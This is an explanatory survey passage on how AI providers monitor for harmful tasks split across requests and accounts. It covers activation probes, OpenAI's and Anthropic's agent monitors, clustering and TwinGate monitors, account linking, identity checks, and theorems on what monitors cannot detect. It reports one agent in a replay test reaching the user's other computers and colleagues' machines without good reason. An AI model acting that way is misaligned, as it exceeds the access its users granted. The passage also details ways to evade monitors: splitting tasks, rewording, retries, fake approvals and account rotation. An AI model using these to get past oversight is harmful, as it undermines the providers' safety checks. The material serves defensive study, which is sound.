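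A third system reads the internal states of the model that is writing the answer. *AERIC* (2026) reports that this can stop a harmful answer early. With the model Qwen3-8B, it raised an alarm within the first 64 tokens for 64.4% of harmful requests, compared with 21.9% for the best of three guard models. With a different model, the figures were 46.6% and 37.5%. The threshold allowed alarms on 10% of safe examples, which is far too many for a service with few harmful users. The requests also stated their harmful purpose openly, so the results show how quickly the method works but not whether it can recognise a split task.

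Reading the answering model's hidden states takes little extra computation because the model computes them anyway. But a company that rents access to a model usually can't read those states, so it would have to run a separate observer model, as TRACES does.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitors read

AI companies use several of these methods on their own agents. OpenAI added a whole-trajectory monitor for its long-running model. When the monitor pauses a session, it alerts the user, who decides whether to continue. This suits cases where an agent goes beyond what its user wanted, but it would offer little protection against a user who is splitting a harmful task on purpose, because that user could tell the agent to continue.

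A full record isn't always enough. In one of the low-severity actions that this monitor missed in OpenAI's replay test, the model found a resource missing, then connected to the same user's other computers and tried to reach some of their colleagues', without a good reason. Searching for a missing resource is ordinary work, so the monitor had to judge when the search had gone too far.

OpenAI's earlier monitor for internal coding agents used GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end, according to IT Brief Australia. An agent that had already started another session could take up to 1,800 more actions in that time, at one action per second.

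OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with four automated layers. The first uses activation probes, which read a model's internal states. The other three are a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People respond to what the system finds. In a layered system, a probe that needs little compute can check all activity, while slower monitors read only the suspicious cases in full. But if the later layers see only what the probe flags, they can't catch a split action that the probe missed.

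Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code does not receive the results of the agent's tool calls. This makes it harder for hostile text in a file or web page to influence the verdict, but it also removes evidence the classifier would need to detect some split actions, such as whether a document the agent opened contained names or only anonymous answers.

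## Linking related activity across accounts

Reading a user's whole history helps less if the user has several accounts, because each account holds only part of it. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a checklist for each user ID of the components that a known kind of attack requires, such as a page that captures passwords and code that sends email. Each session ticks off the components it produced, and the monitor flags the ID once a set share of the list is ticked, for example three out of four. Ticks never expire, and harmless or repeated sessions neither add nor remove any. But a person who produces four components, one from each of four accounts, has only one tick on each list. The paper leaves this case to future work.

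To catch someone who splits a harmful task across several accounts, the provider has to link those accounts. It can look for similarities between their requests, or use other evidence, such as identity documents, payment details and network addresses.

### Clustering requests from different users

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown and colleagues link accounts by what they ask for. They expect the parts of an attack to share subtle features that come from the common goal, even if the attacker disguises each part as ordinary engineering. Their monitor handles each new request as follows:

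1. A language model scores the request, together with the conversation so far, from 0 to 1 for suspicion.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The monitor compares this vector with the centre of every existing cluster and assigns the request to the nearest one. If none is close enough, the request starts a new cluster.
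4. The cluster stores the request and its score, drops exact duplicates and sorts its entries by suspicion.
5. If the evidence passes a threshold, a language model reads the new request alongside the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses it.

A request that scores high, but not high enough for outright refusal, goes straight to this review. Review also starts when moderate evidence builds up across accounts, meaning that the cluster's k highest scores total more than a threshold and at least k entries each exceed a minimum score.

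Suppose k is 3, the minimum is 0.4 and the threshold for the sum is 1.4. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45. A standard monitor that refuses at 0.8 would allow all three, but their scores add up to 1.55, so the clustering monitor reviews them together.

Low-scoring traffic doesn't raise this sum, though it would raise a running total. A large cluster can still trigger a review without any attacker. If 1% of harmless requests score 0.5 or more, a cluster of 100 requests contains one such request on average, while a cluster of 1,000 contains ten, which is enough for a review.

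The reviewing model's input shows which session each entry came from. Its instructions are to give related offensive steps in several sessions more weight than repetition within one, and not to refuse a request just because it mentions vulnerabilities or security competitions.

### Why comparing with cluster centres is affordable

The table shows roughly how much arithmetic each method needs for one new request, given 1,000,000 earlier sessions (N), 1,000 clusters (M) and vectors of length 1,000 (d).

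| Method | Cost grows with | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Regroup all sessions | d × N² | 1,000,000,000,000,000 |
| Compare with every earlier session | d × N | 1,000,000,000 |
| Compare with cluster centres | d × M | 1,000,000 |

The monitor also sorts the clusters by similarity, which adds about M log M operations for M clusters. In tests, the computation needed to find the right cluster grew with the number of clusters, consistent with the formula.

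The language-model review takes far more compute than this arithmetic, so the monitor has to use it rarely. Response times stay close to a standard monitor's for about 99% of requests. The delay mainly affects the slowest 1%, which wait for a review.

### Recall, delay and false alarms

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on attacks in which a weak model supervised GPT-5.2 subagents. Each subagent worked in a fresh conversation and received only a narrow task. The weak model solved none of ten hard security exercises alone. Its success rate rose to 36.7% with ten disguised subagents but fell to 20.0% with 20, so finer splitting can make an attack less likely to succeed.

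The researchers then hid 50 of these attacks among harmless conversations from coding and web-browsing agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations with at least one refusal. Both monitors used the same language model, and the table gives their results as percentages.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
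|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1 to 87.2 | 2.35 to 3.09 |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Standard | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Clustering, more sensitive | 85.0 | 4.30 |
| 100 | Standard, more sensitive | 85.0 | 9.01 |

Clustering improved recall at similar false positive rates, but the standard monitor caught more than half of the attacks without it, so many of them must have contained at least one request that looked suspicious on its own. The clustering monitor also depends on the scores of individual requests to decide when to start a review. Those scores would provide less signal on tasks like DECOMPBENCH's, where guard models labelled about 97% of the parts harmless.

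With only 50 attacks, recall near 60% has a sampling error of about seven percentage points either way. The 10.8-point advantage at a hundred to one is therefore uncertain, although testing both monitors on the same attacks makes the comparison more reliable.

The clustering monitor also raised alarms earlier. With a hundred harmless conversations per harmful one, the measured time to detection fell by about 32%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4, though an attacker could still take many harmful steps before an alarm. Part of this reduction comes from the higher recall, because a missed attack counted at its full length.

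The false positive rates would be a serious problem for a large provider. Out of a million harmless conversations a day, the monitor would interrupt 14,700 at a rate of 1.47%, and between 23,500 and 30,900 at the rates measured with less background traffic. If ten attacks happened that day and recall stayed at 65.8%, the monitor would interrupt about 2,200 harmless conversations for each attack it caught at the 1.47% rate.

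Recall would probably be lower in a real service than in the test, because harmful conversations would be much rarer than one in a hundred and the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Security professionals would probably be refused more often than the average user, since their work resembles the attacks. Brown and colleagues classed hacking exercises as forbidden for the test, but they do not argue that a real service should refuse them.

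### What two months of attacks taught the defenders

Six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see the monitor's suspicion scores and cluster assignments. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs.

An attacker could split related activity between neighbouring clusters by changing names and vocabulary, which delayed the review. The final version therefore matches each request to a set of related clusters instead of a single cluster centre.

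Ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and led to false alarms. The researchers responded by removing duplicates and showing the reviewing model only the most suspicious entries. This reduces clutter, but it doesn't remove harmless old entries that look suspicious.

The monitor also caught repeated jailbreaks, which Brown and colleagues had not designed it to do. People who develop a jailbreak tend to try many variants, which resemble one another even when they come from different accounts. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity accumulated across sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off.

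Some attackers tried to mislead the reviewing model with fake approvals and fake classifier results. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. A monitor that combines accounts is particularly exposed to this tactic because text from one account can affect the verdict on another.

The exercise probably made linking easier than it would be in practice, because six people working on a fixed set of tasks produce far more repetition than the same number of accounts belonging to separate attackers. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who works hard to disguise a task can still complete part of it.

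### TwinGate: linking requests by inferred intent

Clustering by similarity works poorly when the parts of a task have little wording in common. For example, a request for the anonymous staff survey and a request for the office directory may not resemble each other. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to place such parts close together. It assumes that the provider knows nothing about who sent each request, so it uses no account, session or network data.

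It uses two encoders, which are small models that turn text into vectors. One is an ordinary encoder that represents what a request literally means. The researchers trained the other on requests from thousands of split harmful tasks, so that parts of the same task get similar vectors. For a part with vector z and another part of the same task with vector p, the training reduces

loss = −log( e^(z·p/τ) / Σⱼ e^(z·zⱼ/τ) ).

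Here z·p measures how similar the two vectors are, the sum covers all the other requests in the training batch, and τ controls how much small differences count. The loss is low when the two parts are closer to each other than to everything else. Harmless requests appear only in the sum, so training pushes them away from harmful tasks without drawing them toward each other. A version that treated harmful and harmless requests alike performed much worse.

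The training data also includes each complete harmful request. Two parts of a request may have nothing obvious in common, but both are related to the complete request, so training can draw them towards it.

When a new request arrives, TwinGate searches all stored requests for the closest match and applies these rules in order:

- If the ordinary encoder finds a nearly identical earlier request, TwinGate copies the earlier verdict.
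- Otherwise, if the trained encoder finds an earlier request with a sufficiently similar intent, TwinGate blocks the new one.
- If neither encoder finds a match, TwinGate allows it.

The first request of a campaign usually gets through. In one test, TwinGate first blocked an attack at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring three similar earlier requests before blocking raised that average to 4.11 and cut recall from 77% to 51%.

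#### TwinGate's results and their limits

TwinGate blocked at least one part of more than 76% of harmful tasks while wrongly blocking fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate above 10%.

These false positives are counted per request, while Brown and colleagues count them per conversation. If errors were independent, a 0.2% rate per request would produce a false positive in about 3% of 15-request conversations. That is close to the clustering monitor's rate in the test with less background traffic.

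The test also left out many of the honest users who are hardest to tell apart from attackers. Its harmless requests came from general collections of instructions, and a guard model had removed any that looked unsafe. Harmless requests that closely resemble the attackers' would be a harder test. Suppose a nurse and a chemistry student each ask an innocent question that could form part of the same forbidden task. TwinGate may allow whoever asks first and block the other. It would then also refuse anyone who repeats the blocked question, for as long as the record remains.

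TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests per second on four graphics processors (GPUs), compared with about 200 for monitors built on larger language models. It compares each request with every stored one, which is feasible because specialised hardware does this arithmetic quickly. But one of these GPUs can hold only about six million requests, which is roughly the number that arrive in an hour at full speed.

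TwinGate covers a longer period by merging similar old requests into one record and discarding the records that have gone longest without a match. Detection was nearly as good when the memory held only 25% of the test traffic, but much worse at 10%. At 25%, six million records would cover about four hours of traffic at full speed. An attacker could wait longer than that, so a busy provider would need a much larger database.

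The researchers also tested TwinGate against an automated attacker that could adapt to it. The attacker's success rate was about 99% without TwinGate and 9% with it. Rewording every request raised the rate to 16%, and giving the attacker the trained encoder's exact weights raised it to 18%. Extra attempts didn't help much, because TwinGate also stores the failed ones and can match later requests to them.

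That attacker used the same splitting framework that produced the training data. In another test, the researchers excluded one of the three models that had divided the tasks, and the results were only slightly worse. This is encouraging, but people who split tasks by hand could still produce less familiar patterns.

Sun, Li and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of useful parts that can escape detection:

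n ≤ (2R / r)^D.

R is the radius of the region that contains the task's useful parts, r is the smallest angle between two parts that TwinGate would not link, and D is the number of dimensions. With R = 0.5, r = 0.25 and only ten dimensions, the limit is about a million parts. The experiments are therefore much better evidence of TwinGate's value than this guarantee is.

### Network addresses, payments, timing and habits

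Companies that investigate misuse also use evidence from outside the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which three Chinese AI companies collected Claude's answers to train their own models. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and Anthropic's terms forbid this use of it. The companies made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

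Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure. In one campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their traffic. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their services.

A later campaign was larger. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

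Such volumes leave a lot of evidence. But someone who needs only seven requests for a split task could send each from a different account, with little repetition and no regular timing.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tested whether habits can link sessions when little other evidence is available. They simulated attackers who plant hostile instructions for several of a company's agents, and compared sessions by tool use, writing style and timing. Their final score for two sessions is

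K = 0.6 × similarity of tool use + 0.4 × similarity of writing style.

The combined score separated same-campaign pairs of sessions from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. Tool use alone achieved 0.78, writing style 0.71 and timing 0.56. Timing received no weight in the score because it added nothing useful in this test. It may be more useful against large automated campaigns such as those Anthropic described, where one operator spreads traffic across many accounts.

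A harder test compared sessions by the same attacker in different styles with sessions by different attackers in the same style. The combined AUC fell to 0.60. Writing style alone scored 0.27, well below chance, because it rated sessions by different people who wrote alike as more similar than sessions by one person who changed style. Tool use scored higher, at 0.69.

Providers can also make extra accounts harder to obtain. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that an attacker who rotates accounts has to keep creating them and may need different payment or verification methods, so it suggests stronger identity or payment checks. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues similarly conclude that effective protection requires independent evidence of which identities are linked, or a way to make new identities and retries difficult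 or expensive.

### Identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI

Some AI companies now verify identity in certain cases. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says users may have to do this to use certain capabilities, or as part of integrity, safety and compliance checks. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also provides its legal name, address and registration number. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed what share of users will face these checks.

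OpenAI has stricter requirements for security work. Its Daybreak programme gives approved users fewer refusals on some models. According to OpenAI, individual members must verify their identity and have an eligible paid plan and a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity checks include a government ID and a know-your-customer check, similar to those banks use. Organisations go through a separate approval process.

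OpenAI also forbids Daybreak members to resell access or share it with outside users. This matters for linking because a reseller can hide many people behind one account. Anthropic found the reverse problem in one reseller network, which controlled more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

These checks do not cover the accounts that someone splitting a task is most likely to use. A person who turns a forbidden task into ordinary-looking steps doesn't need fewer refusals, so they can stay on a standard account instead of joining Daybreak. The programme could still help indirectly, because if honest security researchers move to verified accounts, a provider can monitor similar work on other accounts more strictly while interrupting fewer honest researchers.

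Criminals can take over verified accounts or recruit their owners, as they do with bank accounts. A physical security key makes takeovers harder but doesn't prevent an owner from lending their account.

### Information shared between companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs the main arrangement for sharing safety information between large AI developers. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous model capabilities. Members may use what they receive only for defined safety and security purposes, and the forum has legal and technical safeguards to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

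Companies can share details of suspected attackers, technical signs of an attack and ways of bypassing safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that companies have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the information to improve their safeguards. It gives no figures for how many campaigns this has helped them detect.

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet (Google's parent company) announced that they would also use the forum to share information about Chinese efforts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it gave authorities and industry partners intelligence from the operations it disrupted, where it considered this appropriate.

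The forum's agreement is much narrower than the shared database of banks' suspicious activity reports. It covers defined threats, so it is better suited to recognising a known attacker than to linking harmless-looking requests from an unknown one.

*BinaryShield* (2025) describes a way for services to compare malicious prompts without exchanging the text. Each service converts a suspicious prompt into a short binary fingerprint that preserves its general meaning but is designed to prevent anyone from reconstructing the original. Another service can then look for similar fingerprints in its own traffic. But the system starts with prompts that already look malicious, so it would miss a split task whose parts raise no suspicion.

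### Privacy and mistaken links

Every method of linking accounts requires the provider to keep or examine more information about its users. In the clustering monitor, one person's suspicious request can lead a language model to read excerpts from other people's conversations. TwinGate needs no names and compares vectors rather than giving old conversations to a language model, but it still keeps a record of what everyone has asked. Sun, Li and colleagues cite privacy as one reason to delete or merge old records.

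Habits can also identify people. Park and colleagues warn that writing-style fingerprints can reveal how a person or team works, and recommend limiting who can access the fingerprints and how long a provider keeps them. They also advise against linking customers of different organisations without explicit rules.

Identity documents are even more sensitive. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic can access the records when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic rules out using identity data for model training or marketing. This limits misuse, but one verification company holding documents for many services is still a risk. ID Tech Wire reports that the US Government Accountability Office has raised a similar concern about federal identity checks.

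Some customers pay for services that keep no record of their requests, which conflicts with monitoring over time. OpenAI requires projects with zero data retention to set up an additional system called Private Safety Processing before they can use its GPT-6 Cyber model.

Linking unrelated people causes false alarms. Suppose an attack has four components, and each honest user has a 10% chance of producing each one. A monitor that raises an alarm at three components would flag about 0.4% of these users if it judged them separately. If it mistakenly combined ten of them into one record, that record would have about a 57% chance of triggering an alarm.

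Monitors can easily link harmless accounts by mistake. Students on the same course may send similar questions from one university network on the same evening, and colleagues may share a payment card and a writing template. Park and colleagues found that harmless sessions also formed clusters because people doing similar work used similar tools.

Even a low error rate in linking sessions produces many false links, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of sessions. Ten thousand sessions form about 50 million pairs. A system that wrongly linked 0.1% of them would create about 50,000 false links.

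Park and colleagues therefore recommend using their score to choose sessions for human review, not to block users automatically. A provider could similarly limit how it uses other evidence. Matching identity documents might justify treating two accounts as one, while similar wording alone might justify only a closer look.

People also need a way to correct mistakes. Anthropic lets users appeal against a ban, but OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed Daybreak verification or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI has apologised for a technical error in its verification process. It then removed access from the affected accounts and asked their owners to apply again.

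## What remains undetectable when accounts cannot be linked

Every method of linking accounts needs some evidence that connects them, such as a shared payment card or similar wording. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues worked out what a service can still do when an attacker leaves no such evidence. The answer depends mostly on whether the service can recognise its honest users. If it can, it can stop a split task at the first attempt while refusing few harmless requests. If it recognises no one, it must either let most split tasks through or refuse many honest people, however good its monitor is.

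### Two worlds with identical traffic

Suppose a service refuses direct requests for a harmful task, but the task needs three pieces that harmless users also request. Three accounts with no visible connection each ask for one piece. The accounts might belong to one person, who combines the answers on a private computer, or to three strangers who never meet. The service would see the same requests, account details and timing in both cases.

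A monitor decides on the first request using only what it has received so far and any random choice it makes. Its input is the same in both worlds, so its decision is too. The record therefore remains identical when the second and third requests arrive. If the monitor allows all three, the harmful task succeeds in one world and nothing bad happens in the other. If it blocks one, it stops an attack in one world and turns away an honest user in the other, and nothing in its record distinguishes the two cases.

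Wu and colleagues used similar reasoning about autonomous loops, where the missing evidence was a dated record of rejections. Here the service doesn't know who receives the answers, and analysing the requests more thoroughly cannot reveal this. Sun and colleagues prove that summaries, risk scores, draft answers and a model's internal states do not help, because the service computes them all from the requests, which are the same in both worlds. The proof does not cover independent evidence, such as verified identities or records of what people did with the answers.

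A single account can serve many unrelated users, or be one of many that the same actor controls. Anthropic investigated one account that belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. It also banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts, some of which also carried requests from two other companies. Illegal resale is now common enough that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre mentions it among the reasons for a recent rise in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

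### The price of stopping a single attempt

A monitor that can't tell the two worlds apart can still stop attacks by refusing some requests in both. Sun and colleagues calculated the best result that any monitor can achieve this way:

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D).

B is the average number of matched benign requests that the monitor blocks during one campaign. D is the sum, over all protected tasks, of the number of benign requests for the piece of the task that benign users request least often.

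Suppose the service protects one task made up of three pieces, which harmless users request 20, 50 and 10 times. The attacker requests each piece once. The monitor then receives 11 requests for the third piece and cannot tell which one is the attacker's. To be certain of stopping the attack at that piece, it has to block all 11, including 10 of the 80 harmless requests, or 12.5%. Blocking the first piece instead would block 25% of the harmless requests, and blocking the second would block 62.5%.

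If the monitor may block only one harmless request per campaign on average, B is 1 and D is 10, so at least 90% of attacks succeed. The monitor can reach this limit by secretly choosing one campaign in ten and blocking every request for the third piece in it. If it instead blocked one of the 11 requests at random in every campaign, it would stop about 9% of attacks and block an average of 0.91 harmless requests per campaign, the same ratio of ten harmless requests blocked for each attack stopped. No rule can improve on this ratio, because any rule that blocks the attacker's request blocks each of the ten lookalikes just as often.

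Protecting more tasks means refusing more harmless requests. If the service adds a second task whose least requested piece has 30 harmless requests, D rises to 40, and the same budget leaves an attack success rate of 97.5% on each task. Growth in traffic doesn't change the percentages, but it increases the number of people affected. With twice as many harmless requests for every piece, fully protecting the first task would still mean refusing 12.5% of harmless requests, but that would now be 20 requests.

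The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The attacker plans all the requests in advance and asks for each piece only once.
- The listed pieces are the only way to complete the task, and no piece belongs to two tasks.
- Nothing the monitor receives indicates which request for a piece is the attacker's.
- The monitor knows which piece of each task harmless users request least, and it can make one secret random choice per campaign.

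The third assumption matters most, and whether it holds depends on how honest users appear to the service.

### Recognising the honest users

Sun and colleagues applied the theorem to their 91 tasks, 365 pieces and 11,393 matched benign requests. If every user looks new, D is 1,998, so a monitor must refuse 17.54% of the matched benign requests to reduce attack success to zero. A monitor that may refuse only 1% of them would let at least 94% of attacks succeed. The required refusal rate falls somewhat if tasks share pieces, because one refusal can then disrupt several tasks. With 80% of the pieces shared, the rate was 13.41%.

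If the service can recognise its honest users, the monitor can reduce attack success to zero while wrongly refusing only 0.80% of requests. In this most favourable case, all the harmless requests for a piece come from one stable group that the service has seen before. The monitor picks one piece of each task and refuses the first request for it from any unfamiliar group. It wrongly refuses the honest group once per task, or 91 times in 11,393 requests, and then lets it through. The attacker is unfamiliar to the service, so the monitor refuses its request for that piece.

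A real service would probably fall between these extremes. The researchers also tried 800 random arrangements in which honest users were partly recognisable. With 1% of matched benign requests refused, the median attack success rate was 80.24%, and the middle 90% of arrangements ranged from 35.96% to 90.85%. A service can therefore gain a lot from knowing its regular customers, but new customers are worse off because the monitor treats them like attackers.

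This advantage mostly disappears once people can try again. To stop someone who makes two attempts at a piece, the monitor has to refuse both, and it then also refuses honest newcomers twice. If β is the share of harmless requests that the monitor blocks, counting retries, and R is the number of attempts allowed per piece, the limit becomes

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1)β))).

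Here d replaces D and is expressed as a share of harmless requests before any retries. In the favourable case, d is 91/11,393. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Attempts per piece | Attack success with 1% of harmless requests refused | Refusals needed for zero attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 37.09 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 92.10 | 11.4 |

In the 800 mixed arrangements, sixteen attempts raised the median attack success rate from 80.24% to 98.75%.

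These figures count every refusal, so an honest person whom the monitor turns away sixteen times adds sixteen to the total. If the service instead counts such a person once, and only if they never get an answer, the total no longer depends on the number of attempts. The better measure depends on the users. Several refusals before an answer may not matter if the user is an automated program, but they probably will if the user is a person. Under either measure, the monitor has to keep refusing the same piece however the user rewords the request.

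### Who learns from a refusal

An attacker knows what a request was for and learns from a refusal that this way of asking did not work. The monitor cannot determine from the refusal whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user. A second attempt doesn't settle the question, because honest people also rephrase refused requests.

Even a strict monitor becomes weak if attempts are free. If the best way of asking for a piece gets through with probability r, the chance of getting it within R independent attempts is

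1 − (1 − r)^R.

If a task needs three pieces and each request has a 20% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries once per piece gets all three 0.8% of the time. With ten attempts per piece, the chance is 71%, and with twenty it is 97%. The monitor can prevent this only by refusing every request for at least one of the pieces, in whatever form, which also means refusing everyone who wants that piece for a harmless reason.

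Sun and colleagues tested this with a standard learning algorithm that received only the monitor's decisions to allow or block. Its median attack success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never adapted. An attacker who knew the monitor's exact probabilities in advance reached 99.8%, so knowing them added little to what the algorithm could learn from the decisions alone.

The experiment assumed that the monitor kept no record of earlier attempts. Retries help less against a monitor that stores failed requests, as TwinGate does, but the stored requests also count against honest users who ask for the same thing.

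### Nine monitors on the same tasks

The theorems describe an ideal monitor, so Sun and colleagues also tested monitors that a provider could build. They started with 500 synthetic programming tasks about computer security and used nine of them to develop the method. Of the other 491, they kept 262 that met three conditions: two commercial models refused the task outright, a local model without safeguards could not complete it alone, and the local model could complete it with help on the individual pieces. For 91 of these tasks, every piece had at least ten matched benign requests.

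Language models wrote the matched benign requests by placing each piece in a harmless setting. The researchers kept a request only if its answer passed the same software tests as the answer to the attacker's version. This makes the detection test harder than one whose harmless requests cover unrelated subjects.

They tuned the monitors on some groups of related tasks and evaluated them on 21 tasks from 20 other groups. A monitor was acceptable if it refused at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated ones. The table gives the results as percentages, for one attempt per piece.

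| Monitor | Attack success | Matched benign requests refused | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Guard model, one request at a time | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Word-pattern classifier, one request at a time | 94.61 | 1.32 | No |
| Adapted TwinGate | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Adapted clustering monitor | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Running summary | 97.64 | 0.64 | Yes |
| Language model with earlier requests and task descriptions | 94.44 | 1.38 | No |
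| Ledger of neutral facts | 100 | 0 | Yes |
| Matching requests to known pieces | 93.88 | 1.42 | No |
| Exact global ledger | 0 | 22.34 | No |

The running summary performed best among the monitors that met the limits, but it stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. Several others met the limits only because, as tuned, they blocked nothing or nothing important.

A provider could not build the exact global ledger, because the researchers gave it exact information about which piece of a task each request would supply. The ledger kept one record for all users together. Once the service had given out all but one piece of a task, no matter to whom, the ledger refused every request for the last piece. This stopped every attack but also blocked more than a fifth of the matched benign requests. A monitor with advance information about all future traffic could have stopped every attack while blocking about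 17% of them, by choosing in advance to refuse the pieces that the fewest people wanted. When the ledger instead kept a separate record for each recognisable group, it blocked no matched benign requests but also stopped no attacks, because the attacker used a new identity for every piece.

Poor understanding of the requests explains only part of these results. Five of the eight monitors' scoring methods separated requests for protected pieces from ordinary traffic very well, with an AUC between 0.969 and 0.989. But the monitors could not detect where an answer would go, and they blocked the attacker's requests about as often as the matched benign ones. On new groups of tasks, the median ratio between the two blocking rates was 1.03 over 1,381 settings.

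Results on those new tasks were no better. Monitors that stayed within the limits left attack success between 99% and 100%. The running summary cut attack success to 2.54%, but only by refusing 64.73% of matched benign requests. In a preliminary check that an effective monitor could score well on the test, the word-pattern classifier held attack success to 8.75% and the matching method held it to zero, but one retry raised both rates to almost 99%.

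The comparison is weaker evidence about particular systems because Sun and colleagues rebuilt earlier monitors to all use the same information. Four of them also relied on a small language model with 2 billion parameters, and a larger model might have done better, as it did in the test of the suspicious-prompt buffer. The exact ledger is more informative because it made no mistakes about what each request supplied and still couldn't meet the limits.

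The 1% limit is debatable, because requests for protected pieces may be a tiny part of a service's traffic. In one simulated mix, they made up 0.061% of harmless requests, so the exact ledger's refusals on the new tasks came to about one in 6,500 harmless requests overall. A provider might accept that rate to prevent a catastrophe. Sun and colleagues object that this way of counting understates the monitor's burden on users, because the refusals fall on the same small group of people, such as security engineers, who would lose about a quarter of their requests for these pieces.

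### Constructed traffic and real attackers

No public data show who combines a service's answers, so the researchers had to decide which simulated users were honest and how recognisable they were. All the tasks concern programming, and every matched benign request began with the same passage, which distorted some of the monitors' scores. The percentages therefore can't predict how often split tasks would succeed against a real provider.

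The two-worlds argument doesn't depend on these data, but it requires the visible traffic to be the same in both worlds. Real attackers may not manage that, because, as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* points out, creating accounts and switching between them can itself produce unusual patterns.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines how much a small difference from honest use helps a monitor detect campaigns that copy a model through many unlinked accounts. A monitor can detect such a campaign only if the campaign's accounts look more coordinated than any group of honest users active that week. Honest users can also look coordinated, such as when a class works on the same homework. If a harmless group behaves exactly like the campaign in 5% of weeks, a monitor that raises false alarms in 1% of weeks can catch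 the campaign at most 20% of the time.

Khilar tested several detectors on real chat records with simulated campaigns added. The detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2%. Harmless teams testing a model from several accounts often set off the same alarms. Some campaigns escaped every detector, but a small model trained on their answers gained at most 42% as much skill as one trained on answers from a detectable campaign. However, the campaigns supplied at least 14% of the accounts in these tests, far more than they would at a large provider. When they supplied 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable.

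When a campaign differs slightly from ordinary traffic, a monitor can collect evidence over time. If each week provides half as much evidence of that difference, detection takes roughly twice as long. Collecting evidence this way helps against copying a model, which takes thousands of answers over weeks or months. It helps much less against a task split into seven requests, which may be finished before the monitor has any useful evidence.

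### Identity, cost and permissions

Besides linking accounts reliably and making it harder to create new identities and to retry, Sun and colleagues name one other remedy, tighter control over what people can do with the answers.

Partial links can help a lot. When Khilar gave a detector 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the campaign's full set, although the test also gave it the campaign's size and favourable thresholds. A provider can also ask for stronger evidence only when it has reason for doubt. Anthropic, for example, may require identity verification when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. An attacker with a few ordinary-looking accounts might never trigger such a request.

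Requiring resources for each identity is an old defense against Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, these attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. A system can demand proof of effort, such as solving a computing puzzle, but a party with ten times the minimum resources can then pass as ten. Douceur also proves that one party can pass as any number if the system tests newcomers at different times, because the same computer can solve one puzzle after another. Requiring each identity to keep spending resources, or to use a resource that nobody can reuse, is therefore a better limit than a single entry test.

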